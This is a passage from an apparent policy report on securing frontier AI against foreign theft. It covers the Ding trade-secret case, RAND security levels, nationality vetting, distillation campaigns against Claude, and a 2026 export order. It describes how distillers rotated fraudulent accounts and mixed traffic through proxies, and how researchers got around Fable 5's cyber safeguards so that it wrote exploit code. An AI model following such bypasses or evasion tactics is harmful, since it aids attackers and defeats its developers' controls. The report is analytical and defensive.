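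Ding began uploading files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. During that time, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Beijing start-up, and he later founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. In March 2024, the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* put the theft at more than 500 confidential files. The department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), a revised set of charges, raised the number to more than 1,000. At trial, prosecutors presented evidence that more than 2,000 pages contained trade secrets.

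#### How Google missed it

The indictment lists Google's security measures in detail, because prosecutors in a trade-secret case must show that the owner took reasonable steps to protect its secrets. Google restricted the stolen material to employees whose work related to it. It logged file transfers, ran software to catch sensitive data leaving the network, and trained employees to protect its secrets. It also had an automatic alert for when an employee's badge and computer appeared to be in different places. A reply to Question 1 that listed all these measures would have looked thorough.

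The access restrictions didn't stop Ding because his job gave him a legitimate reason to see the material. The software that monitored data leaving the network missed his copies. A member of Google's security team testified that it relied on identifying information attached to documents, which Ding's copies lacked, according to The Wire China. The location alert should have gone off in December 2023, when Ding was in China and a colleague was scanning his badge in California, but Google failed to flag the mismatch, The Wire China reported.

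Google had a chance to discover the theft that month. Its security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files to a personal account, and an investigator questioned him by video on December 8. Ding said that he had no other job and wasn't looking for one. He then signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material, and the investigator closed the case, although the earlier uploads were still in Google's logs.

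Ding resigned on December 26, 2023. Two days later he tried to open several internal documents and was denied access to some of them, so least privilege worked in those cases. But Google cut off his network access only after someone outside the company reported that he had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing. Google's investigators then searched his activity history and found the uploads, which had begun 19 months earlier. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

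Google's security officials blamed the volume of data. Their software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, so a rule that flagged only one in 100,000 would still produce 60 alerts a day. That helps explain why nobody noticed the uploads in 2022, but not what happened on December 8, when Google already suspected Ding and had only his history to search. A company that describes its insider-threat program to Congress should therefore say how far back it searches when it catches someone moving files.

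#### The verdict, the sentence and the appeals

In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria denied a new trial but left that question for later, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). He wrote that the government had offered "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company.

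On August 20 the judge threw out all seven espionage convictions and upheld the theft convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with its government, or that Ding intended to give the secrets to any official. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 "he developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

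Chhabria sentenced Ding on September 1 to a year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. The government is appealing the loss of the espionage counts (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his theft conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, along with the start-up program that invested in it and three companies linked to that program.

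The senators wrote four months before the judge's August ruling, so their letters describe a stronger case than now exists. The case is still good evidence that an insider can take valuable AI secrets for a year without being noticed, but it is much weaker evidence that the Chinese government was behind the theft. The Wire China also reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone.

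### RAND's scale of security levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* proposed five security levels (SLs) to describe how well a developer protects its weights. Each level is defined by the attackers a system could probably stop, and each includes the protections of the levels below.

| Level | Attackers a system at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack many targets indiscriminately |
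| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups, industrial spies and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the world's leading cyber powers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those powers |

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, identified 38 ways to steal weights, and estimated how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. They used those estimates to decide which protections belonged at each security level. The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers but differed more about leading states. Their views also varied widely on physical break-ins, supply-chain attacks and recruiting insiders. The upper levels therefore rest on less certain judgments than the lower ones.

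The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for Question 4. At SL2, a developer keeps its weights on servers instead of personal devices and logs sensitive activity, but the level doesn't cover insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest remaining risks. At SL3, the developer adds an insider-threat program, tightens approval for access to the weights, reduces the number of people with authorized access, and uses software that makes the weights harder to copy. At SL4, the developer isolates the weight storage and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave it.

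The scale gives companies a more precise way to answer Question 3, on whether they can "robustly secure" their weights. A company at SL3 should be able to resist a disgruntled employee or a criminal gang, but it would need SL4 or SL5 to claim that it could stop a determined operation by a leading intelligence service. A company that says it has reached a level should say who checked. RAND warned that its lists of protections aren't a complete standard, and that experts can disagree about whether a real system meets them.

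RAND's original scale covers only weights, so it wouldn't fully describe a company's protection against someone like Ding. In July 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapted the scale to techniques and design knowledge. Such knowledge is spread across documents, code and people's memories, and someone can pass on part of it in a short conversation. The paper mainly recommends compartmentalization, which means dividing sensitive knowledge so that few people hold all of it, but researchers who can't see each other's work may repeat mistakes or miss useful ideas. At the highest levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect restrictions on travel, remote work and communication, and say that some measures might take years and need government help.

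#### Where developers stand

Developers' public statements are hard to place on RAND's scale. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk said the labs' levels were "not publicly stated anywhere" and offered a personal estimate instead.

Some companies had published partial information by 2025. In May of that year, Anthropic announced stricter protection for its weights, including two-person approval and limits on outbound data. It aimed these measures mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Its policy did not cover the threat from insiders with standing access to the systems that process the weights, so it fell short of SL3 on insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework, revised in February 2025, recommended RAND security levels for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities. Those recommendations describe the security that future models should have, so a legislator can't use them to determine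 how secure Google's current weights are.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is the first version of a standard that turns RAND's highest security level into requirements for AI data centers. A company that claimed SL5 protection before then could not have cited it. A legislator who wants comparable answers from several developers could ask each one which level it has reached for its most capable model, whether that includes protection against insiders, and which outside team tested it.

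## Questions about employees' nationality

Grassley and Banks's questions about Chinese nationals, their access to model weights and the roles closed to them are the most disputed in the April 2026 letters. They are disputed because officials could use a number collected to measure risk to justify a ban. At least two bans were discussed in 2026. *Congress Moves to Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (Kredo, 2026) describes a bill that would bar Chinese, Russian, Iranian, North Korean and Cuban nationals from every US national laboratory. Administration officials also suggested barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of a June executive order, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, July 2026), which cites The Information.

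In August, however, the White House promised in a science and technology strategy to attract and retain "top-tier global talent" in fields critical to national security. *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (Graham, 2026) describes this as a departure from the previous year's National Security Strategy, in which the White House had complained that global talent "undercuts American workers".

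### The case for asking

Supporters of the questions can point to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges citizens to cooperate with the country's intelligence services. An engineer with a Chinese passport therefore has a legal duty to a foreign state that most colleagues do not have. The state can also threaten relatives who still live in China. *Countering Nation-State Threats*, a speech Olsen (2022) gave as head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, describes Operation Fox Hunt, a Chinese campaign to force people he called dissidents to return to China. Its agents allegedly threatened one target's daughter over social media and brought his elderly father to the United States to warn him that the family would suffer if he stayed. The case is good evidence that Chinese officials use relatives to pressure people in the United States, but not that they have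 done so to obtain AI secrets. Lohn lists Fox Hunt among the ways China has coerced AI researchers into moving there, though he doesn't name any of the researchers.

China also pays for knowledge. The senators' text, published by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, cites Linwei Ding's superseding indictment, which describes state-sponsored recruitment programs similar to Thousand Talents. Some recruitment is covert. In 2021 a federal jury in Ohio convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal jet-engine secrets from GE Aviation. Xu had used a false name to cultivate one of the company's engineers, who was in China to give an invited university talk. The verdict established that an intelligence service was behind the approach, something prosecutors could not prove in Ding's case.

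The rest of the case for asking depends on the value of model weights, which is high enough that even a weak indicator of risk might be worth having if it is easy to collect. Counting employees by nationality takes little effort and bars nobody from a job. It could also help opponents of a ban, because companies do not publish these figures, and without them Congress cannot tell how much talent a ban would remove.

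Supporters can also cite the Department of Justice (2020), which reported that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60 percent of trade secret cases had some connection to China. But these figures depend on where investigators looked, and they describe who stood to gain from a theft, not the thief's citizenship. Even if every thief in those cases had been a Chinese national, the figures would not show what share of Chinese nationals steal trade secrets.

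### How little nationality predicts

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company employs 4,000 people, including 600 Chinese nationals and two hostile insiders. Excluding all 600 would remove at least 598 innocent people. If nationality has no bearing on hostility, there is a 72 percent chance that all 600 are innocent and both insiders would remain at the company.

Now suppose that Chinese nationals are ten times as likely as their colleagues to be hostile. On average, about 1.3 of the two insiders would be among the 600. Excluding all 600 would reduce the risk, but 99.8 percent of the people removed would be innocent, and more often than not at least one insider would remain.

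The company could instead screen people individually. Suppose its screen catches 80 percent of hostile insiders and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. If it screens all 4,000 employees, it should expect to flag 1.6 insiders and about 200 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be hostile. The table shows how the result changes with the group it screens.

| People screened | Insiders flagged | Innocent people flagged | Hostile share of those flagged |
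|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 employees | 1.6 | 199.9 | 0.8% |
| 600 Chinese nationals, if both insiders are among them | 1.6 | 29.9 | 5.1% |
| 600 Chinese nationals, if nationality has no bearing | 0.24 | 30.0 | 0.8% |
| 300 people with privileged access, if both insiders are among them | 1.6 | 14.9 | 9.7% |

Screening only Chinese nationals looks efficient in the second row because the figures there are based on the assumption in dispute. Screening people with privileged access rests on a safer assumption, since anyone who wants to copy the weights needs access to them. Even then, about nine in ten people flagged would be innocent.

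A foreign intelligence service that knows companies watch only Chinese nationals also has a reason to recruit people of other nationalities. Olsen said that China had targeted US citizens with connections to American intelligence, and Khawam and Schnabel note that Beijing's talent recruiters have pursued leading researchers with no ties to China. Neither kind of recruit would appear in the count the senators requested.

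### Talent, trust and the China Initiative

The harm from excluding Chinese nationals depends on their share of the field. In their Just Security article, Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. They also cite a tracker of authors at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, in which 38 percent had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. Of the AI researchers educated in China, 72 percent worked at American institutions.

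These numbers measure where people were born or studied, and some of those people have since become Americans, so the numbers are a poor guide to how many Chinese citizens a given company employs. They do show that a ban would cut into one of the field's main sources of staff. *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (Oschinski et al., 2025), a submission that argued for easier immigration, added that immigrants founded two-thirds of the top AI startups. Lohn, who wants stronger protection against Chinese theft, also wants more visas and a more welcoming climate, because he thinks past US policies that drove foreign researchers away helped China recruit them.

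The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage. Bloomberg News analyzed 50 indictments from the program's web page and found that 38 percent charged academics with fraud for failing to disclose affiliations with Chinese universities, the South China Morning Post reported. Prosecutors accused none of these academics of spying and had dropped almost half of the cases by the time of the analysis. Only 20 percent of the 50 indictments alleged economic espionage.

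Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) report in *Caught in the Crossfire* that about 150 academic scientists were openly investigated and about two dozen of them faced criminal charges. One of those charged was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After his arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later.

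Earlier evidence suggested that such cases were weaker than average. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* examined a random sample of 136 Economic Espionage Act cases from 1997 to 2015, involving 187 defendants, and found that Chinese and other Asian defendants were twice as likely to be innocent as defendants of other races. The study inferred ethnicity from names, so it measured ancestry rather than citizenship, and it acknowledged that part of the disparity might have benign causes.

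Olsen ended the initiative in February 2022. He said genuine security concerns had driven the department's work, but concluded that grouping cases by country had contributed to a perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. The department would keep prosecuting Chinese espionage under a strategy that covered all hostile states, and his division would supervise the academic cases more closely.

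#### The effect on researchers

Two studies have estimated how much the scrutiny harmed American science. Both compared scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China with those who had collaborated only with other foreign countries, before and after 2018. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) covered about 113,000 life scientists and focused on a parallel campaign by the National Institutes of Health, which had investigated at least 214 scientists by July 2021. The group with Chinese collaborators published only about 2 percent fewer papers than expected, but citations to its work fell by about 10 percent.

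*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covered science and engineering more broadly. Scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year than the comparison group. By the end of 2021, 92 percent of them were still publishing, against 95 percent of the others. Many changed research topics to limit the damage, but this did not measurably protect scientists of Asian descent.

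The pandemic complicates both comparisons because China's long border closure probably hurt collaborations with China more than other collaborations, although Jia and colleagues found that the decline began in 2019. Neither study isolates the effect of the China Initiative from that of the other investigations and tensions of those years. The percentages also come from academics, many of whom rely on government grants, so they may not hold for AI companies. The broader finding that the damage reached far beyond the few hundred people under investigation does carry over.

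Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 Chinese-origin researchers at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 61 percent had thought about leaving the country, and 45 percent of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying again. The sample was not random, and they warn that its likely biases exaggerate the harm. They also found that returns to China, which were already rising, sped up in most fields after 2018, but the number who left was very small compared with the number who stayed.

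American universities also continued to hire. In *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024), a study of 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States, about half had entered American academia after 2018. The study interprets this as a sign that more experienced professors had left, but strong recruitment of new ones would produce the same pattern.

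For a company trying to protect its weights, the most serious harm from suspicion may be that employees stay silent about threats. An employee whose parents have had a visit from Chinese security officers can give the company an early warning, but only by revealing the family connection that makes the company suspicious. Olsen made a similar point about the government, warning that mistrust was alienating the communities that China targets. The survey indirectly supports this concern. Among the 445 respondents who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84 percent feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures. People who see disclosure as a legal risk will probably disclose less, though the survey did not cover threats from China in particular.

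These worries have returned. *'China Initiative 2.0'* (Seth, 2026) quotes Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who now represents researchers, who described a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of scientists with links to China, most of which had not yet led to charges. Staff whose company asks about their nationality to answer a senator's letter may have read about these investigations.

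### What employment law allows

US law distinguishes national origin, meaning the country a person or their ancestors came from, from citizenship status, which includes immigration status. The U.S. Code's *Unfair immigration-related employment practices* (2020), part of the Immigration and Nationality Act, bars employers from rejecting applicants or dismissing employees because of their national origin. It also forbids discrimination by citizenship status, but only against certain groups. The Department of Justice's *Understanding the Immigration and Nationality Act’s Anti-Discrimination Provision* lists these as US citizens and nationals, refugees, people granted asylum, and recent permanent residents.

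A Chinese engineer on a temporary work visa is not on that list, so a company may be able to turn her down because she lacks permanent status, but not because she is Chinese. Most national-origin claims against employers with at least 15 workers fall under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which also covers assignments and promotions. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that Title VII allows citizenship requirements unless their purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. An employer that closes a role to Chinese citizens but leaves it open to French ones risks such a claim.

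The exceptions are narrow. An employer may discriminate by citizenship status where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Title VII has a separate exception for jobs that require a security clearance under a statute or executive order. A letter from two senators is none of these, so a company cannot use it to justify closing a role to Chinese nationals.

Under export controls, sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee is a "deemed export" and can require a license. But the Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) warns employers that the controls contain no hiring requirements and do not justify limiting a job to US citizens. For export purposes, a "US person" includes permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. A Chinese citizen with a green card can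 therefore work with controlled technology at an American company without a license, but would still count as a PRC national in the company's answer to the senators.

The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Agreement with General Motors and Announces a New Resource* describes a settlement in which General Motors paid $365,000 in civil penalties. The company had required permanent residents to show a foreign passport before they could start work, and had combined its export-control check with the separate check that new hires may legally work in the United States.

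An AI developer could make the same mistake while trying to be helpful. The forms that confirm permission to work are a poor source for counting nationalities, because employees choose which documents to show and many of those documents don't reveal citizenship. Demanding everyone's passport would be even riskier. The company may already have the information for people whose visas it sponsors or whose jobs involve controlled technology. It could report a total from those records, explain whom they leave out, and withhold any figure small enough to identify someone. If it closes any role to Chinese nationals, it should be ready to cite the law or contract that requires this. Otherwise, its answer to Question 6 could become evidence in a discrimination case.

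### Vetting by access and foreign ties

Khawam and Schnabel propose that companies vet employees more closely the more harm their access could do. They base the proposal on the technology control plan, a written set of rules on who may use controlled technology and under what conditions, which defense contractors and chipmakers have used for decades. For most employees, companies would check only immigration status and government lists of restricted people. They would review the foreign ties of those who query unreleased models or test models for dangerous cyber, chemical or biological abilities. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would go through something closer to a security clearance, with a detailed questionnaire, an assessment of foreign influence and financial vulnerability, and continuing checks.

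The middle level uses a test from US arms export rules, which in some cases allow companies to screen employees for "substantive contacts" instead of nationality alone. Such contacts include regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. Under this test, a company could clear a Chinese citizen with few remaining ties to China but not an American with an undisclosed business in Shenzhen. In that respect the test serves the senators' purpose better than their own question does, because it covers the connections that could be used to pressure an employee.

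Reviewing employees' foreign contacts instead of their nationality does not fully answer critics. Someone whose parents live in Shanghai will probably travel there and call home every week, so a review of contacts will catch many of the same people as a nationality rule. A rejected employee could argue that the test falls more heavily on people of Chinese origin, and under Title VII the company would then have to show that the test was job-related and necessary. A well-run review would ask what a foreign official could do with a given tie, and would not count visits to a grandmother against anyone.

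Khawam and Schnabel acknowledge that some jobs would still require an export license for a Chinese national, and that arms export rules carry a policy of denying such licenses. They would keep these employees out of certain weapons-related tests, but not away from frontier models generally. This still excludes people by nationality, though it affects far fewer of them and rests on an existing legal rule.

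The proposal's hardest problem is keeping assessments secret from the candidates. Most frontier developers are headquartered in California, where an employer that commissions an outside background investigation must disclose its scope, get the candidate's written consent and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the candidate. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. This would build on a June 2026 presidential memorandum that offers AI companies help with vetting. They also suggest that Congress could override California's procedural rules for a defined set of sensitive jobs.

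Either solution would let investigators use information a company could never gather itself, but a wrongly rejected candidate couldn't see or correct the mistake. That matters because most people a screen flags are likely to be innocent, as in the invented example. An independent reviewer with access to the secret file could reduce the harm, but the proposal doesn't include one.

Stricter vetting would not catch everyone either. The United States vets its intelligence officers far more thoroughly than any company vets its engineers, and some of those officers have still spied for China. The company therefore also depends on employees to report pressure early, but Khawam and Schnabel do not address what should happen to someone who does. If an engineer reports a threat to a relative and loses her access because the report counts as evidence of foreign influence, the next engineer has a good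 reason to keep quiet. A company could promise that a prompt report will not by itself end anyone's job, and temporarily move the person to other work at the same pay while it seeks help from the FBI. Legislators could then ask how many such reports a company had received, and how many of the people who made them still worked there a year later.

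## Foreign access through users, customers, investors and testers

Most people who use a frontier model subscribe to it, work for a company that buys access, or test it for a government before release, so they do not appear in the developer's personnel records. A rival company or a foreign intelligence service can pose as any of them. The nine questions in the April 2026 letters do not cover customers, resellers or investors, so a developer that wants to know its full exposure has to look beyond those questions. For each outside group, it can identify the record that lists the group's members and consider who could be missing from it.

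| Outside group | Record to check | Usual blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Account holders | Sign-up details, payment methods, network addresses and usage logs | One operator can run thousands of accounts that each look ordinary |
| Corporate customers | Ownership records up to the ultimate parent company | A Chinese parent behind a company in a third country |
| Resellers and cloud platforms | Contracts, and the reseller's own customer records | The developer sees the reseller, not the person who typed the prompt |
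| Overseas offices and data centers | List of sites that hold weights, and logs of administrators' sessions | Contractors who log in from another country |
| Investors | Shareholder register, board seats and rights to information | The backers of an investment fund |
| Research partners | Agreement, list of named users and end date | Accounts that stay open after the project ends |
| Foreign government testers | Test agreement, and a log of which model versions they received | The testing body's own contractors |

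A developer can learn little about who controls a corporate customer from its name and address. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). To apply a rule like that, a developer has to trace ownership upward. Suppose a Cayman Islands holding company owns 60 percent of a Singapore software firm that wants an account, and a Beijing company owns 70 percent of the holding company. If the developer multiplies the two shares, the Beijing company's stake is 42 percent, so the firm would pass a test that bars majority-owned subsidiaries. But the Beijing company controls the firm, because it can outvote all other owners at both levels. The developer should look for control, and check again after the customer signs up, because owners change.

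Developers have a harder time identifying users who come through resellers, which buy access in bulk and sell it on. Some third-party services also automatically disguise information about their users. The developer can require resellers by contract to identify their customers and keep logs, but it then depends on the resellers' honesty. Overseas sites create a similar dependence. A data center in a friendly country may rely on a contractor's technicians, who log in from somewhere else and would not appear on the local office's staff list.

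The government committee that reviews foreign investment can examine even a minority stake in a company with critical technology if the investor gets a board seat or access to unpublished technical information. The shareholder register often lists only a fund, so the developer should ask who invested in the fund and whether those investors receive its technical briefings.

Research partners and testers often get access that the public lacks, and a list of approved organizations is not enough to control that access. In April 2026 a small group of unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which was then restricted to selected organizations, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Defense One's *Experts call for halt of AI chip exports to China*. Anthropic had already found that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its programs for education, security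 research and start-ups, and it tightened identity checks for those programs.

### Copying a model through its answers

The largest known campaigns against American models used distillation, in which a developer trains one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. This does not require access to the stronger model's weights. The developer writes many prompts about a skill such as fixing code, collects the stronger model's answers, and trains the weaker model to give similar answers. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's attempts, then train the weaker model to earn higher grades.

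Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. *Issue Brief* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, distinguishes such authorized uses from adversarial distillation, which can reproduce a model's main abilities without its safety measures. The copy is usually partial. It may match the original on some tests but fall short on others, and the copier still needs chips to train and run it.

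Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. It released the first set in February 2026. It sent the Alibaba figures to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the chair and senior Democrat of the Banking Committee, in a letter dated June 10. A Reuters report carried by Euronext described the letter.

| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Included in the total of about 24,000 |
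| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Included in the total of about 24,000 |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Included in the total of about 24,000 |
| Alibaba (April 22 to June 5, 2026) | More than 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |

The Alibaba campaign averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day. A programmer who uses Claude at work could easily send more than that, so a daily limit low enough to stop the campaign would also block many paying customers. The developer has to look for links between accounts. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic noticed shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. A single request for a careful data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of linked accounts suggest that someone is building a training set.

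The operators make those links hard to find. One proxy service that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. The operators also adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

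Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and has long supported limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But its evidence is fairly specific. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched data from the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff. OpenAI separately told the House Select Committee on China in February that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distill its models and those of other American companies.

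### What Washington offered and what it asked

The White House responded to adversarial distillation on April 23, 2026, with a National Security and Technology Memorandum, NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, addressed it to the heads of federal agencies, so it placed no duty on AI companies. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, the government committed to share what it knew about the attackers and their methods with the companies, help them coordinate their defenses, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

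The last commitment is the vaguest. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argued that the White House should follow the memorandum with specific penalties and with measures on advanced chips, which distillers need in order to use what they collect. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had gone further the day before by advancing the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the companies and account sellers responsible, require a public list of attackers, and allow sanctions against them. The president could choose whether to impose sanctions, and Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends that discretion as a source of bargaining power.

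The offer to help companies coordinate addresses the risk that competitors would break antitrust law by exchanging information about customers. Without such exchanges, an operator can spread its accounts across several developers so that none of them sees the whole campaign. In April, Bloomberg reported that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting what companies shared, according to Just Security. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, responded to a similar worry in 2014 by stating that the law should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. A comparable statement about distillation would take little effort and would help developers more than another general warning. In June, the president directed senior officials, including the defense secretary and the head of the NSA, to work with companies on preventing the theft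 or copying of advanced models, as Government Executive (2026) reported.

The government made more specific requests in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory issued by the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI on September 8, 2026. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and concluded that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They estimated that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, through millions of requests.

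The agencies recommended three actions to American developers:

- Watch for suspicious prompts, accounts and networks. Warning signs include a new account that immediately reaches its usage limit and a single subscription whose heavy use suggests that a whole team shares it.
- Subtly alter the answers to suspected distillers, so that the data they collect is less useful for training.
- Compare activity with other developers, cloud platforms and resellers.

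The request to alter answers is the most contentious. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reported that in high-confidence cases the agencies wanted developers to do this without telling the user. Secretly altered answers could waste weeks of training, whereas an operator who is openly banned knows to switch to another account. But mistakes would harm honest customers. Suppose a developer has ten million accounts, 25,000 of them fraudulent, and its detector catches 90 percent of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand. It would flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and about 10,000 honest ones. Nearly a third of the users who received altered answers would therefore be legitimate customers, with no reason to suspect the answers and no way to appeal. The distillers might notice sooner, because the agencies found that some of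 them test answers for this kind of defense. Developers that adopt the practice should at least not alter answers to medical and safety questions.

The advisory strengthens Anthropic's case, since the agencies have sources that a company lacks, but some of its details are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until the end of September 2025. They also listed Sonnet 4.5 among the models used to train DeepSeek's R1, which came out in January 2025. These errors are a reason for caution about the agencies' stronger claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, because that claim depends on knowing which data went into which model. They do not undermine the finding that the campaigns took place.

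### The order of June 12, 2026

The most forceful government action on foreign access arose from a different worry, that foreigners might use an American model to break into computers. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organizations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In response to their prompts, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

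The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable, while Anthropic called it narrow. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass.

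Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, in a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a license to export or transfer either model, and under the letter, giving any foreign person access counted as a transfer. The requirement applied to every country and to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Staff with green cards could continue to work on the models because the export rules do not treat them as foreign.

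#### Why the company shut off everyone

As written, the order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But Anthropic disabled them for all customers because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

An online service collects information about where a customer seems to be and who pays. A network address can place a user in Ohio, but it cannot show whether that user is an American or a Chinese student, and someone in Shanghai can route traffic through Ohio. A payment card identifies a bank and a billing address. A corporate customer may give thousands of its own users access through one account, and the developer may not know any of their names.

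Passport checks would work better but take time. Many Americans have no passport, and driver's licenses generally do not prove citizenship. Anthropic said its model had reached hundreds of millions of people. If a company checked 100 million users automatically, and 5 percent of the checks failed and needed two minutes of a reviewer's time, the reviews would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of work for one full-time employee. Even a perfect check would establish only who opened an account, and the distillers' suppliers already share accounts as a business.

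#### How access returned

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption did not mention Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), so Anthropic's foreign staff regained access to Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, before Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organizations, as before the order.

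According to DW, Lutnick wrote that he lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, to notify officials of serious bypasses, and to set aside computing power for government tests.

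### Deemed exports and the order's legal basis

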